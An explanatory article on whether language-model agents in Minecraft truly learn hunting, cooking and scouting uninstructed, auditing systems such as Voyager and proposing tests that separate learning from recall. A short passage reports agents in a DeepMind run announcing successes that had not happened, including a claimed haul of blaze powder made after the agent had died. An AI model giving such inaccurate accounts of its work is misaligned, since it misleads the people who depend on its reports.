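# Emergent skill acquisition in language model agents: hunting, cooking and scouting learned without instruction

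## What it means for an agent to learn a skill uninstructed

A software agent shows emergent skill acquisition when it starts using a useful routine that its designers did not ask for, demonstrate or reward. Researchers have put agents built on language models into open game worlds, most often the building and survival game Minecraft, and have reported that the agents find food, cook it and scout the surrounding land. Some of these agents improved through experience. Others, which look the same on video, used a recipe that their model had already learned from its training text, or ran code in which a designer had supplied part of the routine.

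The claim that an agent learned to hunt uninstructed has two parts. "Learned" means that earlier experience made the agent better at hunting. "Uninstructed" means that the designers did not ask for hunting, demonstrate it or reward it. Either part can be true without the other. An agent can hunt uninstructed on its first morning in the game because the language model already contains knowledge of Minecraft, and an agent told to hunt can improve with practice. Since every agent receives some instruction, "uninstructed" has to refer to a particular skill.

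### Model, context and harness

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. Training on a very large body of text sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions. The context is the text the model receives as input at a given moment, such as instructions, recent messages and the results of earlier actions. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) emphasizes two properties of these models. They draw tokens at random from the predicted possibilities, so the same context can lead to different outputs. Their weights also do not change during use, so a model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next unless its new context includes the old text.

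A language model agent is a language model run in a loop. It reads an observation, chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) defines the harness as all code, configuration and execution logic other than the model itself, including prompts, tools and the control flow of the loop. The harness determines what the agent can perceive and which actions it can take. It may also keep a memory file, which the agent writes in one session and reads in the next. Saved notes, saved programs and changed weights are all forms of retained experience.

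In a run at Google DeepMind, described in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four agents the goal of killing the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. Each agent played by writing and running short JavaScript programs, for example to walk to a spot and mine the iron around it, without seeing pixels or pressing keys. After each program, it read a text with its position, health, inventory and any error, then wrote the next program. The median program ran for 33.5 seconds, and the agents wrote 2,783 programs in a little over 27 hours before the dragon died.

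### The few rules of Minecraft that matter

In Minecraft's survival mode, a player has 20 points of health and a hunger bar of 20 points, which drains over time and is refilled by eating. The player slowly heals when the hunger bar is at 18 or more, can't sprint when it is at 6 or less, and starves when it reaches zero. Cows, pigs and chickens drop raw meat when they die. An adult cow drops one to three pieces of raw beef, according to the Minecraft Wiki, and each piece restores 3 points of hunger. A furnace cooks a piece of raw beef in ten seconds into steak, which restores 8. The player makes the furnace from cobblestone or a similar stone and needs fuel for it, such as coal or wood.

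A full day and night last 20 minutes. Zombies, skeletons, spiders and other monsters appear at night and in dark places. A player who dies drops everything and starts again at a fixed point. In *Agents in Games* (2026), the start-up investor Y Combinator described a three-hour run with 50 agents in which 22 of the 34 deaths came during the first night.

Agents usually control a player through Mineflayer, an open-source JavaScript library from PrismarineJS. Its documentation lists commands for reading health, tracking creatures, attacking, crafting, digging and managing an inventory. A program can also locate any nearby block within milliseconds, where a human player would have to look around. Faldor and colleagues write that the library on its own "does not know how to play", but some add-ons automate parts of play. One walks the player around obstacles to a chosen point, one handles fights,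 one collects blocks, and one, Auto Eat, feeds the player. Each add-on a designer installs removes steps the agent would otherwise have to get right.

### Breaking the skills into steps

Steak in an agent's inventory is weak evidence that the agent can cook, because a cow that dies while on fire in Minecraft drops steak directly. An agent can also have raw beef without having hunted, since the Minecraft Wiki gives a 48.6% chance of finding it in a village butcher's chest. An assessor should therefore split each skill into steps and look for each step in the log of programs, outputs, chat and game events.

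Hunting takes four steps: find, approach, strike and collect. A program first reads the list of nearby creatures and picks out a cow. It then moves the player closer and attacks until the cow disappears from the list. When the player collects the beef, the count of raw beef in the inventory goes up. An agent that kills the cow but leaves the beef behind has completed only three of the steps and gets no food.

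Cooking takes five steps: get a furnace and fuel, load the furnace with the fuel and raw beef, wait, take the steak out, and eat it. The raw beef count falls when the agent loads the furnace, the steak count rises when it takes the steak out, and the hunger bar rises when it eats. Waiting takes planning because eight pieces of beef need 80 seconds in one furnace, and in the DeepMind run a program stopped after 60 seconds unless the agent chose another limit. The agent must set a longer limit or remember to come back.

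Scouting means travelling, recording what is there, returning or reporting, and using the record. If the record is never used, scouting is hard to tell from wandering. Ada, the agent that became the leader in the run by Y Combinator, kept a settlement plan with coordinates for a kitchen furnace, six wheat crops and a forest to the east. This plan is evidence of recording and reporting. Evidence of use would be a later program, ideally another agent's, that goes to the forest's coordinates and cuts wood there. The plan also assigned two agents to "dawn hunting", which shows that Ada planned a hunt, but not that one took place.

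Agents' chat messages need the same check. One agent in the DeepMind run announced a success that had not happened and withdrew the message two minutes later. Another reported coming back with twelve portions of blaze powder, an ingredient the team needed, one second after it had burned to death.

### Five origins of one behaviour

Suppose the log records every step as an agent finds a cow, kills it, cooks the beef and eats the steak. That behaviour could have any of five origins.

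| Origin | The cow under this origin | Evidence in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the designers | A rule in the harness starts the hunt whenever hunger falls below 14 | No model output precedes the actions; the sequence stays the same when another model runs in the harness |
| Asked for in the prompt | The designers included the words "find food and cook it" | The sentence itself, in the text that the harness placed in the context |
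| Recalled from training text | On its first morning the agent writes that cows drop beef and furnaces cook it, then acts on this | The plan names the result before any observation could have revealed it |
| Worked out on the spot | The agent has no information about the animal, gets an unfamiliar item, eats one raw, heats another and compares the effect on hunger | Trials, including failures, and a stated belief that changes after an observation |
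| Retained from experience | In an earlier session the agent saved a note or program for cooking beef, and it now uses this | The agent opens the note or calls the program before acting, and the contents lead back to the earlier session |

An assessor can settle the first two rows by reading the harness and the prompts, if the designers publish them. In the DeepMind run, the only helper the harness loaded was the pathfinding add-on, so designers' code handled the walking and the agents had to work out the rest. The one paragraph of instructions about the game named the dragon as the only goal, yet one agent was scouting for food within the first 15 minutes. Food is useful in a long game whether or not anyone mentions it, and this scouting was uninstructed. The designers did instruct note-keeping, by telling the agents to record mechanics and strategies in memory and to build reusable tools.

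It is much harder to tell whether an agent worked something out or recalled it. *Lomekwi* (Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu, 2026) discusses Voyager, an earlier Minecraft agent that ran on GPT-4. To obtain rotten flesh, a player has to realise that zombies drop it. The paper points out that this step was trivial for GPT-4, which had basic knowledge of Minecraft from training. The same applies to getting beef from cows. A model can also recall a recipe without writing it into a plan, so a log with no stated recipe does not rule recall out. Hardly any log from the ordinary game could therefore establish that an agent worked out how to cook a cow; that would take a game with unfamiliar rules. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) provides twenty such games, including one in which stealing a colleague's lunch, rather than working hard, leads to promotion.

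A skill is usually easiest to trace when it comes from retained experience. Nineteen minutes into the DeepMind run, one agent warned the others about a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting command and explained how to avoid it. A helper function with the fix then appeared in 655 programs, written by all four agents. Another way to check the source of a skill is to delete the record. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) reports that removing a written technique from the notes of its agent, Eko, also removed the skill.

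In most real hunts, the steps have different origins. For example, the designers' code may move the player to the cow, while the fact that beef needs a furnace comes from the model's training and the herd's location comes from a note written the day before. It is better to identify the origin of each step than to assign a single origin to the whole hunt.

### A working test of learning

An agent has learned a skill if retained experience raises its average score on a held-out task, one that the agent did not receive while acquiring the skill. The comparison is with an otherwise identical agent that lacks the experience:

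**learning = mean score with retained experience − mean score without it**

In the cow example, a test might start with an agent spending ten game days in one world and keeping notes. The assessor then places it in a new world, hungry, with cows and stone within reach, and counts the steaks it eats in 20 minutes. The assessor runs this trial twenty times with the notes and twenty times with an empty memory file, keeping the model, prompts, commands and time limit the same. If the agent averages 9 steaks with the notes and 4 without, experience added five steaks. If it averages 9 in both cases, it can cook but learned nothing about cooking in those ten days. The trials need a new world because in the old one the agent could use its notes to find the cows, and knowing where they graze there wouldn't help it elsewhere.

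Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, built a benchmark around this subtraction. They run a system through a series of related problems, first with its history and then without, and take the difference in reward on each problem. This cancels out whatever makes a problem easy or hard for that system regardless of its history. They call the difference gain, and they introduced it because a strong system can earn a high reward without learning. Gemini 3 Flash with its full history in context and GPT-5.4 with a notepad had the same normalised reward, 8.0%, but their gains were 16.4% and 7.8% of the room for improvement each had without its history. The largest gain of any system they tested, all of them on models from early 2026 or before, was 25.4%.

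Memory can also make an agent's results worse. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, describes notes that a language model repeatedly condensed. They helped at first but later pushed results below those of an agent with no memory. Evidence that an agent stores and retrieves notes is therefore not enough to show that the notes improve its performance. *Learning on the Job* (2026) makes the same distinction. It examines whether memory changes the outcome of a task, whereas many memory benchmarks test whether an agent can recover an earlier fact.

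One impressive episode cannot pass the test, because the test compares two averages and an episode provides only one score towards one of them. Both averages also vary widely by chance. The model samples its tokens at random, Minecraft generates its terrain at random, and an agent that happens to start beside a herd will seem skilled at hunting. Asawa and colleagues averaged five runs per task, and the gain for one of their better systems was still 20.1% plus or minus 9.1 points.

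Improvement within a single run is also weak evidence of learning. Far fewer agents died on the later nights of the Y Combinator run than on the first, but the agents had also given up most risky work and sat in closed shelters. Testing whether memory of the first night caused the change, and whether it made the agents better at surviving outdoors, would require a second group without that memory.

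### Why the weights need not change

A model's behaviour depends on its weights and its context. *Memento-Skills* (2026) concludes that an agent with fixed weights can adapt only through its input. For example, if the harness places the line "cook beef before eating, furnace needs coal" from a memory file in the context, the agent may collect coal on the way home when it otherwise would not have. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) similarly defines continual learning in language model agents as updates to the harness that retain and refine memories and skills for reuse in later tasks.

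Li and colleagues measured the effect with weights held fixed. Agents played each of the new games for five or ten episodes, and the harness either put the complete record of earlier episodes into the context or discarded it. Kimi K3 averaged 48.0 points with the record and 31.9 without it, and Claude Opus 5 averaged 48.2 and 36.6. Between early and late episodes, Kimi K3 gained 16.9 points with the record and Claude Opus 5 gained 11.4. Without it, Kimi K3 gained 0.3 and Claude Opus 5 lost 5.1. Recall is an unlikely explanation, since nobody could have read the rules of these games beforehand. However, half of the games repeat exactly the same puzzle in every episode, so some of the benefit may come from remembering a solution rather than from learning a skill that would transfer.

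### A stricter view and a looser one

Some researchers reserve the word learning for changes inside the model. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, argue this at length. They do not deny that notes and saved programs make an agent more successful, and they consider stored notes the right choice for products today. Their objection is to treating this as internalised learning. A person who writes a lesson in a diary has it only when consulting the diary, while a person who has absorbed the lesson has it everywhere. An agent with thousands of notes about cooking begins every session with the same model as on its first day, and if someone withholds the notes, the acquired competence goes with them. (Their criterion is slightly wider than the weights proper. It includes add-on weights and any other learned policy that persists.)

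Xu and colleagues also give a mathematical argument about new combinations. Suppose a game has 20 ingredients, and so 190 pairs, with an unfamiliar rule for what each pair produces. An agent that stores examples answers correctly for every pair it has stored. For the rest, it relies on what the fixed model can infer, and they assume that this accuracy has a ceiling, *a*. To reach an overall accuracy of *t*, the agent must then store at least (*t* − *a*) / (1 − *a*) of all pairs. With a ceiling of 60% and a target of 90%, that is three quarters of them, or 143 pairs. The requirement grows roughly with the square of the number of ingredients. A model that learns the rule itself through training can need far fewer examples, because the number depends on how complicated the rule is.

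The argument depends on the ceiling. Xu and colleagues accept that if a fixed model can infer the rule from a few examples in its context, *a* reaches the target and the disadvantage disappears. They have not tested whether the gap appears in leading models with matched computing budgets, and the comparisons they cite favour training on some tasks and stored text on others.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the agent. The survey *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) classifies a memory that grows around a fixed model as an adaptation of the agent's tools, and reserves "agent adaptation" mainly for changes to the model. This boundary is inconvenient for anyone judging a system as people will use it, because the model acts together with its memory file. The working test therefore applies to the whole agent. It also covers changed weights, in which case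 the comparison is with the model before the update. As the stricter view suggests, an assessor should still record where the experience is stored, because a skill in the weights is much harder to inspect or remove than one in a text file, which anyone can read, copy or delete.

Under the looser view, any new successful behaviour is learning. This is close to everyday speech and requires no comparison group. It is adequate for some questions, such as whether a system can find food unaided, which one verified success can answer whatever the behaviour's origin. Faldor and colleagues use the word this way when they title part of their account "learning the dragon". The dragon killed the agents 69 times. Between attempts they wrote down rules, such as approaching it only while it perches, and eventually they climbed pillars of dirt to destroy the crystals that kept healing it. Most people would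 say that the team learned, but there was only one team and one run, and no one knows how a team without those notes would have done.

The looser view has more trouble with recall. An agent that cooks beef on its first morning has done something new and successful, although the model already contained the recipe. If the agent's memory were deleted overnight, it would cook beef again the next morning with no record of having done so before, and under the looser view it would have learned to cook a second time.

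## Listing what the designers supplied, with Voyager as the example

An agent that cooks beef may be using a recipe from its model's training text, a sentence in its prompt or a function a programmer wrote. The prompt and the function are easier to check than the training text because an assessor can open the files that contain them. Anyone who wants to call a skill uninstructed should therefore begin with a harness audit, which means reading everything around the model and listing whatever bears on that skill.

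The Minecraft agent Voyager is a good system to practise on. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, published its prompts, much of its control code and the items from every run, so an outsider can follow nearly every step. Voyager ran on GPT-4 and its scores are now only of historical interest, but later Minecraft agents have reused its code and even the wording of its prompts.

### What to put on the list

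- Prompts: every sentence that names the activity or its result, including sentences inside examples and answer formats.
- Observations: what the harness reports to the agent, such as the names of all animals within 32 blocks, which a human player would have to look for.
- Action commands: each command the agent can call, and which steps of the skill it completes.
- Hand-written skills: longer programs for a whole activity, such as one that makes a furnace, finds fuel and cooks.
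- Hints: comments in code, worked examples and error messages that give away a rule of the game.
- Success checks: whatever decides that a task is finished, whether this is code, a model or a person.
- Restarts: what the agent keeps when it dies, and where it starts again.
- Human help: any task, correction or advice that a person gave during the run.

The audit has to cover every prompt in the system. In Voyager, the clearest instructions about hunting are in sample code, separate from the prompt that contains the overall goal.

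### How the loop worked

Voyager made several calls to language models, each with its own prompt. Wang and colleagues named the first call the automatic curriculum. In it, GPT-4 received the agent's state and its lists of completed and failed tasks, and proposed one new task. The cheaper GPT-3.5 then wrote general advice on how to do the task. The harness combined this advice with the latest feedback from the game and searched the skill library for the five saved programs that matched best.

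Next, GPT-4 wrote a JavaScript function for the task, and the harness ran it in the game. This produced progress messages from the control code and, if the function was faulty, error messages. Another GPT-4 call, the critic, read the agent's new state and judged whether it had completed the task. If not, the critic listed what was missing, and GPT-4 revised the function using the progress messages, errors and criticism. After four unsuccessful rounds, the harness recorded a failure and requested another task from the curriculum.

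When the critic reported success, the harness saved the function. GPT-3.5 wrote a short description of it, and an embedding model turned the description into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so the harness could use the numbers to find the function later. In 309 test searches, the right skill was among the five results 96.5% of the time. GPT-4's weights never changed, so the agent retained its experience only in the saved functions and the record of tasks.

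### What the designers asked for

Wang and colleagues describe Voyager as exploring without human intervention. This is accurate for the main runs, although the designers had already given the agent a great deal of written direction. In a separate demonstration, people criticised the agent's building work or divided it into smaller steps, and with this help it built a house and a portal.

The curriculum prompt contains the sentence "My ultimate goal is to discover as many diverse things as possible". It lists the forms a task may take, including "Kill [quantity] [mob]" (a mob is any creature in the game) and "Cook [quantity] [food]". The designers also told GPT-4 to look for rare resources and better equipment, and to avoid tasks that involve building, planting, trading or digging a shelter. *VoyagerVision* (2025) describes the prompt as focused on collecting resources, from wood to diamond.

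The other prompts contain more about food. The code-writing prompt includes a worked example of exploring until a pig comes into range, with a comment that pigs are usually on the surface. It also includes a sample command for killing a pig and collecting what it drops. The advice prompt includes "How can you obtain food in the sparse jungle?" as a sample question. The critic's examples include a successful kill and a successful meal.

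Voyager's designers asked for killing and cooking by name, demonstrated a pig hunt, and set up a check that approved successful kills and saved the code. Hunting in Voyager therefore meets none of the three parts of the definition of an uninstructed skill. GPT-4 still chose which animal to hunt, when to hunt it and whether to cook the meat.

The designers also controlled when GPT-4 received each piece of information. At the start, the curriculum prompt gave only the agent's position, its equipment, the blocks around it and basic belongings such as wood, coal and simple tools. The prompt added nearby animals after the agent had completed five tasks, the full inventory after seven, and the hunger bar after fifteen. Any hunt GPT-4 proposed before the hunger bar was added could not have been a response to it.

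### One piece of beef, step by step

The published prompts and code are detailed enough to reconstruct how the task "Cook 1 beef" would pass through the loop. Suppose the agent has coal and a furnace in its inventory but no meat, and cows are nearby.

| Step | Supplied by the designers | Supplied by the models |
|---|---|---|
| Propose the task | The goal of diverse discoveries, the "Cook" format and a list of nearby animals | GPT-4's choice of cooking, and of beef |
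| Give advice | A request for suggestions and, optionally, pages from a Minecraft wiki | GPT-3.5's explanation that cows drop beef and a furnace cooks it |
| Search the library | The search method and the limit of five programs | Functions that GPT-4 wrote earlier, such as one for smelting iron |
| Write the program | Commands for exploring, killing, placing and smelting, with examples | The order of the commands, and the words "cow", "beef" and "coal" |
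| Run the program | Code that kills the cow, walks to the meat and operates the furnace | Nothing new |
| Read the errors | Messages that name what is missing | GPT-4's corrections |
| Check success | The instruction to look in the inventory, with examples | GPT-4's verdict that there is cooked beef |
| Save and reuse | The library, and the rule that a program needs the critic's approval | The program, its description and GPT-4's later decision to call it |

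Two of the designers' functions carry out most of the steps of hunting and cooking. killMob finds the nearest animal of a given name within 32 blocks, attacks it, walks to where it died and picks up the meat, which covers all four steps of hunting. smeltItem goes to the furnace, loads it, waits 12 seconds and takes out the result, which covers three of the five steps of cooking. The designers had therefore planned for the waiting time. The other two steps are getting a furnace and fuel, and eating the food. Mineflayer has a ready-made command for eating.

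GPT-4 wrote the code that connected these parts. One of its saved functions, for smelting five pieces of raw iron, checks whether the agent has a furnace, makes one if it does not, looks for a free space beside the player, places the furnace there and calls smeltItem with coal. A similar function would cook beef. No human wrote the smelting sequence for the agent, although GPT-4 had already learned a lot about Minecraft in training.

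Some of the error messages also contained game knowledge. For example, if the agent tried to make an iron chestplate without enough metal, the control code reported that it needed seven more iron ingots. A model that did not know the recipe could learn it from the message. Yu and Lu (2024) note this in *ADAM* when they compare Voyager with their own agent. An audit should list such messages as hints.

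The success check could pass an agent that had not done the task. The critic received only the final inventory, so cooked beef left over from an earlier task could pass as new. The designers told it to count a full hunger bar as success at eating, so an agent that was never hungry would also pass. The critic sometimes missed real successes too, for example by not recognising string as evidence that the agent had beaten a spider. *Odyssey* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024), a later system built on Voyager's environment, gave its critic the inventory from both before and after the task.

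The agent did not have to eat the cooked beef, which counted as a new item either way. Dying was only a minor setback, because the harness revived the agent on nearby ground with its inventory intact. Cooked meat in Voyager's inventory therefore shows that the agent could collect items as instructed, but it is poor evidence that the agent could keep itself fed.

### What the results measured

Voyager collected an average of 63 different items in 160 prompting iterations, where an iteration is one round of writing code. Its three trials produced 63, 58 and 67 items. AutoGPT, a program that divides a large goal into smaller ones, was the best of three agents that Wang and colleagues adapted for comparison. It collected 11, 22 and 25 items. The ratio of 3.3 compares Voyager's average with AutoGPT's. The other two agents never collected more than five items.

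This result shows that the complete system was much better at collecting items, which its designers had asked it to do. The comparison agents had a similar instruction, to explore the world and get as many items as possible. The item lists also show a difference in cooking that the paper does not discuss. Every Voyager trial produced three kinds of cooked food, while none of the comparison agents cooked anything. In one trial AutoGPT had cod, coal and a furnace, but no cooked cod. Voyager's prompt named cooking as a possible task, which may explain the difference. But AutoGPT also lacked the curriculum, the library and the success check, so the comparison does not establish the cause.

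Minecraft players progress from wooden tools to stone, iron and diamond, and Voyager reached these milestones up to 15.3 times faster than AutoGPT. That maximum is for wooden tools, which took Voyager 6 iterations on average and AutoGPT 92, with a standard deviation of 72. Without its skill library, Voyager needed 7, so saved skills explain almost none of the 15.3-fold advantage. The designers had also included the ingredients of a wooden pickaxe in one of the critic's examples. The library may have helped more at later stages. Iron tools took 21 iterations with it and 29 without it, and only the version with the library made a diamond tool, in one run out of three.

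Removing the critic, which the designers had supplied to determine when a task was finished, reduced the number of items by 73%. Part of the loss may be wasted effort. Without a critic, the harness went through all four rounds of code on every task, so a budget of 160 iterations would cover only 40 tasks. Choosing tasks at random from 101 items that Voyager had previously obtained reduced the count by 93%, because many tasks came up before the agent had the tools for them. Neither ablation tests whether the agent would have looked for food by itself. Testing that would require keeping the curriculum but removing its goal and its "Kill" and "Cook" formats, and the designers did not report such a run.

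Voyager also travelled 2.3 times as far as the comparison agents. Distance measures only the travelling part of scouting, and the designers had written into the curriculum that the agent should explore and not stay in one place.

The best evidence of learning comes from a transfer test. Wang and colleagues emptied the agent's inventory, placed it in a new world and gave it four tasks it had not attempted before: making a diamond pickaxe, a golden sword and a compass, and filling a bucket with lava. Each agent had three attempts at each task, with up to 50 iterations per attempt.

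| Agent | Successful attempts | Average iterations, by task |
|---|---|---|
| Voyager with its library | 12 of 12 | 18 to 21 |
| Voyager without its library | 11 of 12 | 26 to 36 |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 4 of 12 | 30 to 39 |
| AutoGPT alone | 0 of 12 | none succeeded |

The comparison in the first two rows is close to the working test of learning. The library made Voyager faster on all four tasks, although three attempts per task is a small sample. AutoGPT's improvement shows that the saved programs were useful outside the agent that wrote them, but they call the designers' commands and would fail in a harness without them. The test does not show whether an agent can learn skills without instruction. The researchers chose all four tasks, none of which involves food, and the library came from a curriculum they had instructed to seek tools and equipment.

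### Systems that were given more

In Odyssey, the designers supplied most of the actions. Liu and colleagues gave the agent 40 primitive skills, compared with 18 in Voyager, and 183 compositional skills that combine them. Killing an animal, cooking food and eating each take a single command. The longer programs also include steps for meeting their prerequisites. If the agent calls the diamond-mining program without an iron pickaxe, the program makes the pickaxe first. The language model proposes a next step, then picks one program from a short list of candidates.

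With this library, the agent obtained a diamond within ten minutes in 92.5% of 120 runs. That figure mainly measures the quality of the programmers' code. Cooking meat was much less reliable, even though the designers had written in the planning prompt that the agent must kill an animal first. In a test with five attempts per model, GPT-4o succeeded three times. A 70-billion-parameter model that Liu and colleagues had trained further on questions and answers from Minecraft wikis succeeded twice, its 8-billion-parameter version once, and two other small models never. A success in this test shows that a model could select and order ready-made parts for a task it had received, not that it found out how to cook or decided to do so unasked.

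ADAM shows that the number of supplied skills can be misleading. Yu and Lu wrote 47 skills by hand, of which 41 were actions for collecting, crafting and smelting and six were basic movements. They replaced the names of the 41 actions with letters, so the agent had to find out what each one did. It ran an action several times and recorded which items disappeared and which appeared. A language model then guessed what the action required, and the harness tested each guess by removing one item at a time. Suppose the model guesses that making planks requires logs and a crafting table. The action fails without logs but works without the table, so the agent keeps only logs as a requirement.

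ADAM worked out the requirements of all 41 actions in this way. When Yu and Lu changed the game's recipes, it still obtained diamonds in two of three runs, while Voyager, which relied on GPT-4's knowledge of the real recipes, never made an iron tool. Voyager's error messages may still have described the old recipes, which would have put it at a disadvantage. ADAM was given more ready-made actions than Voyager, but it also found out more about how the game worked. It also had help from the harness, which started each experiment in a new game with chosen items already in the inventory, and from the prompt, which explained in general terms what crafting, collecting and smelting were.

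The same paper shows how much observations can matter. Voyager normally received its coordinates, the names of surrounding blocks and the type of landscape as text. It found a river in two of three attempts with this information and in none without it. An agent that receives the word "water" in a list of nearby blocks has less scouting to do than one that must recognise a river on the screen.

In a third system, the designers supplied both a goal and locations. *Project Sid* (Ahn, Becker and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments at the company Altera in which 30 agents lived in a Minecraft village for 20 minutes and took up roles such as farmer, miner and guard. All the agents had the same personality traits and the same community goal, to survive together and create an efficient village. They also began with memories of useful places, including the coordinates of a pasture full of sheep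 and pigs, so an agent could have walked straight there and found food without scouting.

Some agents became scouts, but only in villages where the designers had changed the community goal to creating a military society with strong defences. The goal did not mention scouts, so the agents must have derived the role from it. It would be fair to call this uninstructed if the goal is also reported. It is less clear whether these agents actually scouted, because GPT-4o assigned the roles by reading sets of five aims that each agent had stated, and the label therefore describes what an agent intended to do.

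An audit also helps when comparing systems. The best agents in *Project Sid* collected more than 70 different items, and Voyager's collected 63, but the two systems were tested under different conditions. Voyager's agents had information about more of the blocks around them and kept their belongings when they died. Wang and colleagues counted prompting iterations, while Ahn and colleagues measured time. Ahn and colleagues warn against a direct comparison.

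### Separating a supplied action from a supplied goal

A command that attacks the nearest animal is a supplied action. It makes hunting easy, but the agent still has to decide to hunt. "Find food" is a supplied goal, which gives the agent a reason to hunt but no method. A report on an agent's hunting should state which of these the designers supplied, because a supplied action weakens the claim that the agent learned how to hunt, while a supplied goal weakens the claim that it decided to hunt on its own.

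| | The designers supplied the goal | The designers did not supply the goal |
|---|---|---|
| **They supplied the action** | The agent followed an instruction with a ready-made tool | The agent chose to hunt, but the designers' code did the hunting |
| **They did not supply the action** | The agent found or recalled a way to do what the designers asked | The choice and the method both came from the agent or its model |

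Hunting in Voyager belongs in the top left cell. The search for food in DeepMind's run is closer to the bottom right, since Faldor and colleagues named only the dragon as a goal and supplied code only for walking. The following checks place a skill in the table:

1. Search all prompts, sample code and checking instructions for words such as "food", "eat", "cook", "kill" and "hunger", and for the names of animals. Any sentence that asks for or recommends the activity is a supplied goal.
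2. Look for comments on what counts as a good state. Voyager's prompt explains that a hunger value above 15 means the agent is not hungry. This does not ask for food, but it points towards it.
3. Read the success check and any scoring rule. If cooked beef earns points or completes a task, the designers have supplied a goal even if they never mention beef.
4. For each command, write down which steps it completes and what the agent still has to decide. Voyager's killMob completes all four steps of a hunt nearby, but the agent has to choose the animal and the moment, so it is a supplied action.
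5. Find out whether any code acts without a call from the model. An add-on that feeds the player automatically supplies both the action and the goal, and the eating is scripted behaviour.
6. Record the wider goal. If the designers asked the agent to survive and it began to hunt, the hunting may be uninstructed, but the report should mention the instruction to survive.
7. If possible, delete the relevant sentence or disable the command, and run the agent again several times. If it stops looking for animals once the sentence is gone, the hunting depended on a supplied goal. If it still follows cows but can't kill them once the command is gone, it depended on a supplied action.

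## Telling discovery from recall

A harness audit covers only what the designers wrote, not what the language model learned from its training text, which for a game as popular as Minecraft includes guides, recipes and advice from players. In *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023), researchers measured this knowledge before any play began by asking Codex, an OpenAI model from the early 2020s, for the recipes for 391 Minecraft items. Codex gave the exact recipe, quantities included, for 55% of them, and for 69% of the 37 items on the path to better tools. For 84% of all items, it correctly stated whether a player needs a crafting table or a furnace. Today's models presumably know most of what Codex got wrong.

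An agent that puts beef in a furnace on its first morning is probably recalling the recipe rather than discovering it. An assessor can check by asking the model before the run what a furnace does to beef. If the model answers correctly, any cooking that follows is probably recall. A wrong answer is less informative, because the model may still recall the recipe once it has a furnace and raw beef. A better check is to change the game so that recall gives no answer or a wrong one. Researchers have done this by renaming objects, altering rules and building unfamiliar worlds.

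### Renaming objects

If a cow is renamed "k" and a furnace "x", a model can't draw on what it knows about those words, but it may still recognise the game. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), researchers disguised tic-tac-toe in several ways. The mildest disguise replaced X and O with B and W and omitted the game's name. The models played about as well as before, and their written reasoning often identified the game from its rules alone. They recognised it much less often under heavier disguises. The researchers concede that a model that recognises the game may be using strategies it remembers.

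Most models would probably recognise Minecraft too, even without the word "furnace", from the mechanics alone: an animal drops an item, a stone box burns fuel, and the item restores more hunger after time in the box.

### Altering the rules

When a game's rules are altered, recalled answers become wrong, and an agent recovers only if it learns from its failures. *Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test in a text version of the game. The agent had to find out what each of 67 items requires and whether to mine, craft or smelt it. It started with guesses from a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and three plans written by people. After each attempt it was told only whether it had succeeded. A correct choice always worked in this version, so the agent could not fail through clumsy play when it knew the right answer.

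The researchers then changed the required materials, the required actions or both. At the strongest setting, the agent could obtain 9 goal items from prior knowledge, down from 16. The score is the share of the 67 items whose requirements the agent had recorded correctly after 3,000 steps.

| Who corrected the agent's record after failures | Original rules | Altered materials and actions |
|---|---|---|
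| Code corrected both materials and actions | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Code corrected materials, the model corrected actions | 0.93 | 0.12 |
| The model corrected materials, code corrected actions | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Nobody corrected either | 0.46 | 0.11 |

The correcting code removes an action from the model's options when it has failed repeatedly for an item. When all three actions have failed, the code treats the materials as wrong and tries those of similar items that the agent has already obtained.

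Under the original rules, the agent in the second row scores almost as well as the one in the first. Results from the altered game show that most of its score came from what the model already knew about mining, crafting and smelting. Someone who tested the agent only on the original game would have credited it with learning.

The model that failed had 7 billion parameters, and its failure doesn't show that language models in general cannot revise what they know. Yu and Lu gave GPT-4 Turbo records of actions in a game with altered recipes. Its guesses about the requirements contained 0.1 wrong or unnecessary items on average, and all 35 were correct after experiments to check them. A 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that they had trained further on Minecraft recipes ended with 5 of 35 correct under the normal recipes and none under the altered ones. Reasoning from records mattered more here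 than knowledge of the game.

Altered rules can also make an agent look worse than it is, because even an expert human player would lose time trying the old recipes first. Voyager took an average of 8 steps to make a wooden tool in the normal game and 95 in Yu and Lu's altered one, and the difference includes time spent unlearning the old recipes.

### Unfamiliar worlds

Designers can avoid this drawback by inventing the rules of a new game. In Li and colleagues' twenty games, current models improve with experience. With a harness that let them keep records and run calculations, Claude Opus 5.5 gained 23.0 points between the early and late episodes, and GPT-6 Astra gained 23.8.

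Li and colleagues separated discovering a rule from memorising a solution by running games in two versions. One version repeated exactly, while the other changed the characters, objects or layouts every episode but kept the same rule. Claude Opus 5 improved by 4.10 points per episode in the repeating version and 3.51 in the changing one, while Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.90 and 2.23. In one run of an office game, Opus 5 applied a rule about earlier bosses to new ones, while Sonnet 5 tested each new boss's preferences again. Some weaker agents kept choosing the same menu position after the menu had changed.

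This is good evidence of discovery, although the games are much narrower than Minecraft. They give the agent a goal and list the valid actions at every step, so the agent doesn't have to think of the action that would reveal a rule.

### The locked doors of *Lomekwi*

In their July 2026 study *Lomekwi*, Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues combined a new world with random names and measured where discovery breaks down. An agent in a vault must open *n* locked doors within a fixed number of actions. Examining a door drops one of *T* kinds of shard and the key to a random door, which may be a key the agent already has. One pair of shard kinds combines into a machine that gives the agent the key to any door it is used on. The agent is told that it can combine objects, but not that a machine exists. It can win by building the machine or by grinding, the researchers' term for examining doors until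 every key has turned up.

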